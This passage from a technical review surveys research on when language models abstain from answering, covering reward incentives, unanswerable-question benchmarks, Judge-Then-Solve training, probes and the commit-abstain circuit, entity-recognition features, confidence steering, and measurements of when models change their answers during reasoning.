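The recipe clearly beats R-Tuning, which trains on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method. Its advantage over TruthRL is small and comes from one model. Across three versions of TruthRL, the recipe's error rate was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model tested, and 0.3 points higher on average on the other two models. The results therefore show that a developer who can read the model's internal vectors and has graded answers for fitting the probe can get most of the benefit of training a model to abstain without doing that training, but they don't show that the training is useless.

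The experiments also bear on the argument about incentives. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with +1 for a right answer, −1 for an error, and −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining. Under these rewards, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% or 75% respectively. Yet the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward for abstaining didn't always lead to more answers. The models didn't learn to follow the scoring closely even when trained on it directly. The external cut-off avoids this problem because a developer can move it without retraining.

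### Questions that nobody could answer

The factual questions in these tests all have answers, which the model may or may not know. Other questions leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight.

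Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some depend on events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question. They used Llama 3.1 8B to measure how often a model abstained when it should have. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

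Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. Training two models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, than the models they were built from. Abstention worsened even in mathematics, where the training had raised accuracy on answerable problems. When a question lacked necessary information, the two models often invented it. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often, but they then gave a definite answer.

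Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made s1.1, one of the two reasoning models, more accurate on answerable problems. On unanswerable problems, the model abstained just as often for one dataset and less often for another. The other model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, followed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The researchers suspect that the rewards used in training favour confident, definite answers.

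That explanation attributes the problem more to training for reasoning than to the length of the reasoning, and *PhantomBench* (2026) offers some support for it. In its tests, too, reasoning models made things up more often than other models when they lacked the relevant knowledge. But a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, made things up less often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

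### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The doubts in the written reasoning suggest that the models partly recognize the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported this mismatch between recognizing the problem and abstaining, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it. A language model read each piece of reasoning and judged whether the tested model had recognized that something was missing. By this measure, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized the problem on 52.9% of incomplete questions but abstained on only 21.1%.

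Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide first. Before any attempt at a solution, it must check what the question provides and write either "answerable" or "unanswerable". After "unanswerable" it has to stop and abstain. The model first trains on 1,091 examples of this format, then by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with and without missing premises. It earns reward for keeping to the format, for acting on its own verdict, and for the result:

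| | Gives the right answer | Gives a wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Incomplete question | – | 0 | +1 |

Another term, between −0.1 and 0.1, favours shorter text when the model fails to abstain on an incomplete question and longer text when it fails to solve a complete one.

Gu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the result, and with a prompt to check for missing information first. They tested on similar mathematics problems and on four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions. All figures are percentages.

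| Model and method | Incomplete: notices | Incomplete: abstains | Complete: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on the result | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the result | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
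| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

(For Qwen after reinforcement learning on the result, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 77.8%, but 69.4% fits its other figures.)

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they noticed a gap. The format helps explain this, because it permits only abstention after that verdict. Noticing the gap is harder. After training, Qwen was no better at this than with the prompt, and it still missed more than a quarter of the incomplete questions.

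However, the trained models also abstain on 5–8% of complete questions. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, training lowers the DeepSeek model's score by 2.4 points per 100 complete questions and raises it by 69.9 per 100 incomplete ones. Training therefore improves its total score when more than about 3% of questions are incomplete.

The reward also limits what the model can learn about its own ability. On a complete question, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns −1, so the model should guess even if it has almost no chance of solving the problem. Let p be the chance that a question is complete, and q the chance that the model solves a complete question. Answering earns p × q on average, and abstaining earns (1 − p) − p. The model should therefore answer whenever p is above 1/(2 + q), which is at most one half. The threshold rule would make it abstain when q is low,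 but this reward trains it to abstain only when the question seems to lack something.

### Longer reasoning on solvable problems

Longer reasoning looks better on problems that do have an answer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) gave two reasoning models the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. They cut the reasoning off at lengths from 500 to 8,000 tokens, and added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. A program then computed the probability the model assigned to its final answer, and withheld the answer if this was below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.95.

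The two models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, both have 32 billion parameters and solved similar numbers of problems when they had to answer everything. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, and the confidence threshold was 0.95, the DeepSeek model did much better at long reasoning lengths. As it reasoned for longer, its confidence in its correct answers rose, even though it was finding more of them.

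The accuracy of the answers that passed the threshold sometimes fell with longer reasoning, but a model's total score can still rise when this happens. Suppose a right answer gains a point and a wrong answer loses one. If a model first answers 3 problems, all correctly, and after longer reasoning answers 20, with 16 correct, its accuracy falls from 100% to 80% while its score rises from 3 to 12.

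With only thirty problems, each one moves accuracy by 3.3 points. Jurayj and colleagues also conclude that longer reasoning helps the models tell right answers from wrong ones. That requires confidence to rise more for right answers than for wrong ones, and they report no AUROC or similar measure of this.

### Why the two results are compatible

Every AIME problem gives enough information to determine its answer, so a model can find the answer by reasoning longer and then has good grounds for confidence. If a question depends on a dog's weight but doesn't state it, the model can't work out the weight by reasoning longer, and generating more text only gives it more opportunities to assume one.

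The two studies also measured different things. Kirichenko and colleagues looked at whether the model itself abstained in its reply, whereas Jurayj and colleagues had a program withhold answers. That program might not do well on the dog question, because the probability of the final answer partly measures how well it follows from the reasoning before it. If the model assumes a weight of 20 kg, the answer 100 mg follows with near certainty, and the program would let it through.

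Averaging over many pieces of reasoning would give a better measure:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning).

If half of the samples assume a weight of 10 kg and half assume 20 kg, then the answers 50 mg and 100 mg each have an overall probability of about one half, although each looks nearly certain within its own sample. Comparing samples, as in the agreement check of Kalai and colleagues, would reveal this uncertainty, but not if the model always assumed the same weight.

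Longer computation can improve a model's decisions about when to abstain if the uncertainty comes from unfinished computation, but it can worsen them if the question lacks necessary information. The model has to distinguish these cases before it can determine whether to continue.

### Stopping when doubts accumulate

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use a separate program that counts phrases expressing doubt as a model reasons, and stops the model when there are too many. To choose the phrases, they compared reasoning on 400 school mathematics problems with reasoning on the same problems after removing information, and collected 102 phrases typical of the second group, such as "impossible to determine". After the model stops, the developer can have the system abstain or ask for the missing details.

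"Too many" depends on how often the phrases occur when the same model works on proper problems. One of their two rules uses the average gap μ between phrases and its standard deviation σ. After t tokens with N phrases, it computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(t σ²/μ³).

If μ and σ are both 100 tokens, the expected count is 10 phrases in 1,000 tokens, and 20 phrases would give Z = 3.2. Because the program checks every 250 tokens, the limit must be stricter than for a single check. For 20 checks and a 5% chance of a false stop, the limit is about 2.8, so the program would stop the model here.

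The other rule makes fewer assumptions. The program records the highest density of doubt phrases at any check for each of, say, 99 proper problems, and uses the 95th smallest value as its limit. A new proper problem of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this limit. Neither rule needs examples of bad questions from the new subject or access to the model's internal vectors.

Xie and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models and report that stopping early saved computation and improved reliability, most clearly in mathematics. They chose test problems unlike those used to set the limit, which is realistic but means that the 5% guarantee no longer strictly holds. The guarantee also covers only false stops. If a model assumes a weight for the dog without expressing doubt, the method has nothing to count. The unchanged models in Gu and colleagues' experiments recognized a gap in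 only about half of the incomplete questions, which suggests that counting doubts would miss many of the others.

### Pauses and filler

No published study appears to have measured abstention or calibration with and without pause or filler tokens. Goyal and colleagues varied the number and position of pauses but reported only the models' performance on each task. Baherwani and colleagues use "token calibration" to mean adjusting different kinds of filler to the same length, which is unrelated to confidence.

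The nearest work is *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (2024), which aims to reduce made-up answers by rewriting the prompt and inserting two, five or ten pause tokens, depending on how abstract the preceding text is. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) cites it as evidence that pauses can make models more reliable. But the method combines pauses with paraphrasing, so its overall effect can't be credited to the pauses. Made-up answers may also have become rarer because the model answered correctly more often, rather than because it declined more often.

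The existing filler experiments can't settle this either, because the models had to answer every question. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, c is 1 when a model answers every question, so the term with G_dis disappears and the 16-point gain is all G_ans. The gain doesn't show whether the model could better identify the 66% of questions it still got wrong.

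A direct test would give a model complete and incomplete versions of the same questions, with and without pauses, and let it abstain. Error rates would be compared at the same answer rate, so that a model couldn't look better just by answering fewer questions. Pauses may help on incomplete questions because they add parallel computation, and checking whether each required quantity appears in the text is parallel work, like checking the pairs in 3SUM. But the fixed-pause loss of Goyal and colleagues trains only the answer that follows the pauses. Unless some of those answers are abstentions, the loss doesn't reward using the extra positions for such a check.

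## Whether models carry an internal signal to answer or abstain

Gu and colleagues used a model's written reasoning to judge whether it had detected a gap in a question. A model's internal vectors may also encode the gap even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Claims about such a signal come in three strengths, and each needs its own test.

1. The information is readable. A probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's vectors.
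2. The information is causal. When researchers change it inside the network, the model answers or abstains differently, and a random change of the same size has less effect.
3. The model acts on it reliably. Without any intervention, the model abstains where its vectors indicate an unanswerable question and answers elsewhere.

Several studies show that the information is readable and, in some models at least, causal. Models act on it much less reliably.

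### A probe that does better than the model

The LessWrong post *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,369 questions from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary quiz questions with predictions, hypotheticals and other questions that have no definite answer. At layer 15 of 32, a linear probe separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each kind) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

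The model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), according to the post's counts. Its abstentions were therefore almost unrelated to answerability as the dataset defines it. Some may still have been right, since a model can lack the answer to an obscure quiz question.

The probe result also calls for some caution. SelfAware's creators took the answerable questions from existing datasets and constructed the unanswerable ones, so a probe might separate the two partly by style. The author similarly worries that the probe could be tracking something like plausibility.

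### The commit-abstain margin

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers. They started from the logits, the token scores that go into the softmax. They put 17 tokens that open an abstention in one set and the rest of the vocabulary in the other, and defined the margin as

Δ = (highest logit of a committing token) − (highest logit of an abstaining token).

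Suppose "Oasis" has the highest logit of the tokens that commit to an answer, at 14, and "Unfortunately" has the highest of those that abstain, at 12. The margin is 2, so "Oasis" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Unfortunately". The models in this study always output the most probable token, so the sign of the margin determines whether the reply begins by committing or abstaining.

The researchers measured the margin at the last input position in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about topics such as unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 ask for information missing from the accompanying passage, and those in MuSiQue lack one of the several documents needed to answer them.

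The margin predicted answerability with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Its sign matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time. Yet the margin fell on the answering side for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases unsupported commitment and attribute them to a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

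The opposite error was just as common. On average across the ten models, 29% of the answerable questions were on the abstaining side. Qwen 9B, which had the fewest unsupported answers, would have abstained on 45% of the answerable questions. A general bias towards answering therefore can't explain all the errors.

### Splitting the margin into parts

Every attention head and every feedforward network (also called an MLP layer) adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is a sum as well:

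Δ = κ + v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K.

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ covers the starting vector and constants. The model's last step scores each token using a vector specific to that token. To get v_k, the researchers take the difference between the vectors for the top committing token and the top abstaining token, then compute its dot product with the component's output. They keep the final normalization at its original scale so that the parts add up.

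For example, one KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. The feedforward network in layer 19 contributed +8.27, while those in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73. Without layer 19's contribution, the margin would have been −0.33. (KUQ counts this question as unanswerable, though "yes" seems a defensible reply.)

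### Finding the parts that matter

A component can make a large contribution without distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. To find the components that do, Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They froze the model and trained only the gates, with the loss

L = −average(s × Δ) − λ × Σ g.

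Here s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and a higher g means a more open gate. The average is higher for gates that raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

Training begins with λ at zero. Two separate runs then continue from the resulting gates, one with a positive λ that pushes every gate open and one with a negative λ that pushes every gate shut. If a component matters to the margin, its gate resists one of these pushes.

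| When pushed open, the gate | When pushed shut, the gate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| opens | stays open | commitment-promoting |
| stays shut | shuts | abstention-promoting |
| opens | shuts | irrelevant |

The two groups that resist make up the circuit. It contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 4B. About a quarter of the circuit's components were feedforward networks. A component counted only if it got the same label in at least eight of ten runs with different starting gates.

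A component's label shows which kind of question it adds more to the margin on, not whether it pushes towards answering. The paper's appendix gives the example of a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It is labelled "abstention-promoting", though it pushes towards answering on both. By the same rule, a component that adds −0.3 on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones is "commitment-promoting", though it pushes towards abstaining on both, and more strongly on the unanswerable ones.

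### Early answering, late abstaining

The signed contributions are better evidence about timing. The researchers summed them from the bottom layer to the top, for unanswerable questions only. Through the first 80% of the layers, the total grew towards answering, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. After that, it turned sharply negative when the model abstained. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way up, then fell, but not far enough to make the model abstain.

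The labelled components follow a similar order, although the gap varies a lot between models. At 70% of the network's depth, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones by 2.5 to 1 on average. Across the whole network, the two groups were about the same size.

A component's contribution includes only what it writes directly towards the output tokens. If an early layer detects that something is missing and a later layer turns this into "Unfortunately", only the later layer's effect is counted. So although the abstaining signal reaches the output late, the network may represent the problem much earlier. The LessWrong probe could detect answerability halfway through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten models in this study.

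### Removing and amplifying the parts

Nguyen and colleagues then removed each group of components. The middle columns give the percentage of all test questions on which the decision changed.

| Components removed | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1 | 7.8 | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7 | 3.4 | −0.17 |

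Removing the abstention-promoting group reduced abstention overall, but two models account for this result. In Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini, the removal switched 53% and 45% of all decisions from abstaining to answering. Across the other eight models, switches in the two directions were about equally common (9.2% and 9.5%).

Surprisingly, removing commitment-promoting components made the models answer more. These components add less to the margin on unanswerable questions, so some of them probably push the models towards abstaining there. Removing them made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, whereas removing the same number of random components lowered AUROC by only 0.069.

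Amplification had more orderly effects. This table shows the error rates, in percent, when the researchers tripled the output of the components.

| Components amplified | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7 | 41.5 |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8 | 21.0 |

This is good evidence that the components affect the decision. But the two error rates add up to between 61 and 63 in every row, so amplification works like moving a threshold. It trades one error for the other without helping the model tell the questions apart.

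The researchers also multiplied each group's outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group nearly eliminated false abstentions, but the models still answered 26% of the unanswerable questions when the abstention-promoting group was amplified. The researchers conclude that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee an abstention on their own.

A less interesting explanation is that amplification broke the network. Amplification this strong overwhelms everything else in the residual stream, and a network that outputs a random token would count as committing, because all but 17 tokens are in the committing set. The study uses random components as a control for removal but reports no such control for amplification.

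### A classifier that reads the parts separately

The separate contributions contain some information that is lost when they are summed. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components, 16 to 64 per model, plus a few summary statistics. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, a gain of 12.2 percentage points over the sign of the margin (69.2%). A linear version gained 10.6 points. A similar classifier that used random components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the gating had found useful components.

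Most of this gain comes from answering more questions, as the false abstention rate fell from 0.320 to 0.127. Since half of the test questions are unanswerable, the accuracy figures imply that the rate of unsupported answers fell only from 0.296 to about 0.245. The classifier's main effect is to prevent unnecessary refusals, although the paper presents it as a response to hallucination.

The gain was 21.6 points on KUQ and 7 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks. Questions about the future or unsolved problems are fairly easy to recognize as a type, which may partly explain the difference. The average gain was 6.9 points on two datasets left out of training. The classifier also works outside the model, so its success adds evidence only that the information is readable.

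The circuit doesn't account for every decision. The sign of its total matched that of the full margin 88% of the time. In one exception, Ministral 3B answered a SQuAD question about whose key figures returned to parliament, although the passage mentions only a party whose key figures did not. The circuit's 20 largest contributions added up to −5.22, in favour of abstaining, but the rest of the network added 6.6 in the other direction, bringing the full margin to +1.38.

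The study doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming The Smiths as the band that first played at the Boardwalk. The fixed list of opening tokens can also miss unusual ways of declining, although lists of 8 to 36 tokens gave similar results. The margin describes the model just before its first output token. In most cases where it didn't match the full reply, the model had begun with an answer and then declined. The margin would be a poor guide to whether a reasoning model will answer, since such a model may write thousands of tokens first.

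### Known and unknown names

The earlier paper *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied one common reason to abstain, a lack of information about the person or thing in the question. It tested two Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

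They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a vector down into a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. For instance, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The unknown-name feature has a causal effect on whether the model declines to answer. When the researchers added it to the residual stream of the smaller chat model, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream itself, so the test shows that the feature can cause refusals but not how much it normally contributes to them. Stronger evidence came from editing the model's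 weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, which sharply reduced refusals. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

The feature also appears to interfere with recall. Adding it reduced attention from later positions to the name, especially in the heads that normally retrieve facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, which had no chat training, so later training to decline seems to have reused a distinction the model had already learned.

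They also searched for features that predict wrong answers when the model doesn't decline, which the commit-abstain study leaves out. The best such feature in an earlier Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates, for example, on statements that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features were active by default in any chat, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because his name did not suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

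This mechanism fails when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact the question asks for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers had inhibited them enough.

In Haiku, abstaining is the default and recognition overrides it, whereas the ten models of Nguyen and colleagues lean towards answering until late in the network. Both accounts may be right, since the models and methods differ and the Haiku analysis covers only a few prompts, but they imply different remedies. Strengthening the abstaining signal might help where it is present but too weak. In the Karpathy example, the signal was wrong because it tracked whether the name was familiar rather than whether the model knew any of his papers.

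### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The best evidence that models act on an internal signal comes from testing them on answerable questions with an explicit option to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without that option and then with it. A model's confidence in its original choice predicted whether it later abstained. This effect was about ten times as large as those of other factors that might explain abstention, such as the type of question.

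In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the model's confidence directly by adding a vector only 1.5–6% as long as the residual stream, far smaller than the one in the entity experiments. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. However, they built the vector by contrasting questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it barely did, so the vector may have carried a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence.

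The prompt also encouraged abstention. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advised that it was better to be "safe than sorry". Even with this prompt, a fifth model, Llama 70B, abstained only 4% of the time, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

Kumaran and colleagues report that models also used their confidence to follow a stated threshold. A stated threshold had little effect on Moon's smaller models, so this ability may depend on model size or on the multiple-choice format.

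### Unexpressed restraint in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text, show how much the prompt can matter. For *TRAPSBench* (2026), Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni produced 1,404 pairs of test cases from simulated physics videos. In one case of each pair, the model can determine the outcome. In the other it can't, because a wall hides the event, the video stops too early, or the question asks for something the video doesn't show. They scored each model by

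accuracy × (abstention rate on undecidable cases − abstention rate on decidable cases),

with negative scores set to zero. Always abstaining scores zero, and so does never abstaining. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292.

Prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient raised its abstention rate from 30% to 83% on undecidable cases, but only from 1.5% to 4.2% on decidable ones.

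Probes on three open models could often distinguish decidable from undecidable cases, even when trained on one type of problem and tested on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best pairing of training and test problem types reached an AUROC of 0.91. It still reached 0.87 when the researchers kept only undecidable cases that the model had confidently answered, along with their decidable partners. The worst pairing reached 0.57. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best layer for each pairing.

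They then added a vector for "undecidable" while the models worked on decidable cases. The table gives the percentage of abstentions before and after.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that permits "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 1 | 11 → 54 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 → 17 | 25 → 39 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13 → 50 | 16 → 50 |

In Qwen, the added vector had almost no effect unless the prompt permitted abstention. Pramono and colleagues compare the ordinary prompt to a gate that keeps the signal from affecting the output. This blocking is only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so a result about causal influence in one model under one prompt may not hold elsewhere.

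*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports similar evidence that a model can represent answerability without being asked about it. The paper identifies a direction in a vision-language model's vectors by prompting the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. This direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 under the judging prompt and 0.90 when the prompt simply asked for an answer. The paper attributes the failure to abstain to training that rewards answering. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, but probe results alone can't identify the cause.

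### A possible test with added positions

If the signal to abstain arrives late and is often too weak, extra computation before the answer might strengthen it. This is a conjecture, and no published study appears to have measured the commit-abstain margin in models given pause or filler tokens.

Pause tokens could help if the signal is weak because the network lacks room for parallel checks. They add no depth, so they would help less if the signal comes late because it depends on a long chain of earlier steps. A written verdict does add depth, which may partly explain why Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve works.

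An experiment could measure the margin on matched answerable and unanswerable questions with 0, 10 and 100 added positions. If the margin's AUROC improved with more positions, transplants like those of Brauer and colleagues could test whether the added positions carry the signal. If they do, transplanting cached filler from an unanswerable question into an answerable one should make the model more likely to abstain.

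## How models drop an answer they had begun to favour

The commit-abstain margin describes a model at one moment, just before its first output token. To find out whether a model abandons an answer, researchers track its preference over time, usually before it has stated anything. They stop the computation at successive points and measure how probable each answer would be if the model had to reply then.

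### Forced answers

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3 models after every sentence of their written reasoning. At each stop, they closed the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer, and recorded which answer the model favoured.

Suppose the favoured options after each of seven sentences are C, C, B, C, C, D, D. The single B is probably noise, while the move to D may be a real change. Datta and colleagues therefore counted separately any departure that reversed itself within a few sentences. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, each piece of reasoning contained about three of these brief flips. A study that counts every flip will report far more abandoned answers than one that requires the new answer to last.

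Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions, averaged over all tasks. Not counting brief flips, it changed its answer on about half of the multiple-choice questions but almost never when it had to choose a software tool. After its last change of answer, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average.

### Commitment time and lead

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, made the measurement at every token. For a yes-or-no question, they computed

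δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p(yes) is the probability that the model would complete its reply with a "yes" from that point. If only these two answers count, the share for "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−δ). They then defined three quantities.

- Answer onset is the first output token at which a program can read the answer from the text.
- Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which the eventual answer leads with δ at least 2 in size (a share of 88% or more), provided that the other answer never takes the lead again before onset.
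- Lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

In this example the model eventually answers "yes", and δ stays constant between the listed tokens.

| Token | δ | Share for "yes" | Why it is or isn't the commitment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.6 | 7% | "no" leads |
| 20 | +2.2 | 90% | "no" takes the lead again at token 25 |
| 25 | −0.5 | 38% | "no" leads |
| 30 | +1.1 | 75% | δ is below 2 |
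| 33 | +2.4 | 92% | commitment time |
| 38 | +1.8 | 86% | "yes" still leads, so commitment stands |
| 41 | – | – | the word "yes" appears (onset) |

The lead is 41 − 33 = 8 tokens. The model favoured "no" and later dropped it, though its text never showed this. Letting the model finish from each point would have missed the change, because a model that always takes the most probable token reaches the same ending from anywhere along its path.

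In most of the problems, Qwen3-4B had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, its parity and a verdict. The mean lead was 17 to 20 tokens on three versions of this task, and 31 tokens on another task, which was to identify the larger of two sums. In a repeat with stricter control of the format, the mean leads fell to 3.5 to 4.7 tokens on parity and 13.7 on the comparison.

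Some of that lead may be trivial, because in the basic version the fourth line already states whether the total is even, a few tokens before the verdict. A lead of 3.5 tokens could mean only that the model had just written the answer in other words.

The leading answer changed two to seven times per problem on the parity tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped the model once the magnitude of δ reached 2 and its sign had stayed the same for three tokens. On parity, the leading answer at that point matched the final one only 51–52% of the time, which is about chance. Parity depends on the last digits of all four numbers, so a strong preference before the model has added them is probably a guess. On the comparison task, where a rough estimate of size is often enough, the answers matched 95% of the time. In the stricter repeat, rules tuned on other examples did much better,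 matching the final answer in 89–100% of cases.

Commitment in this sense doesn't imply that the answer is correct. The model got ten comparisons wrong in the first experiment, and in eight of them it had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. The measure also can't detect a move towards abstaining, because it compares only "yes" with "no". One of them leads even if the model is about to write "I don't know".

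### Changes of answer without words

Some models reason in internal vectors and write nothing until the end. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it with a random number of repetitions, so its output layers can turn the vectors after any repetition into a prediction. That prediction is exactly what the model would output if it stopped there, whereas a logit lens gives only an approximation.

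Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 questions with four options each and ran it for 30 steps. They repeated every question 25 times, shuffling the options at random. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. Huginn gave the options roughly equal probabilities at first, then favoured "fish", and later favoured "echinoderm".

The researchers counted a change as backtracking only if one option led for at least three steps in a row, and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. To find out which answers the model dropped, they measured how close each option was in meaning to the question.

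| Dropped answer | Share of backtracks |
|---|---|
| Wrong option closest in meaning | 72% |
| Second closest | 22% |
| Least close | 6% |

Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, but that figure should be 33%, because the 72% covers only the three wrong options. The preference is still clear. The model seems to start from a rough association between the question and an option, which later steps often override.

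The new answer was correct in 52% of backtracks. Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking. They probably mean a relative increase, from about 39% to 52%, because an increase of 34 percentage points would put accuracy in the other cases at about 18%, worse than guessing among four options. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the answer helped. To show that, they would need to report how often the model dropped a correct answer, which they don't.

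Predictions settled sooner when the wrong options had nothing to do with the question. With plausible options, the unsettled phase lasted 54% longer. (The abstract describes the easy version as 54% shorter, but the figure in the results makes it about 35% shorter.)

In a third version, Cui and Ye replaced the correct option with another wrong one. The probabilities then stayed spread across the options through all 30 steps, which they interpret as the model recognizing persistent uncertainty. A system could perhaps use this spread as a reason to abstain. But four poor options could produce an even spread without the model separately representing that the correct one is missing. Cui and Ye also didn't test whether the spread distinguishes these questions from hard ones that include a correct option.

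### When later steps lose a correct answer

Looped models can also abandon correct answers, so a change of answer is not necessarily a correction. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), models trained to answer after 32 loops were always correct at that point, but only 22% of those answers were still correct after 64 loops. Changing which positions the training loss covered raised that share to 99.8%, which shows that the drop came from how the models were trained.

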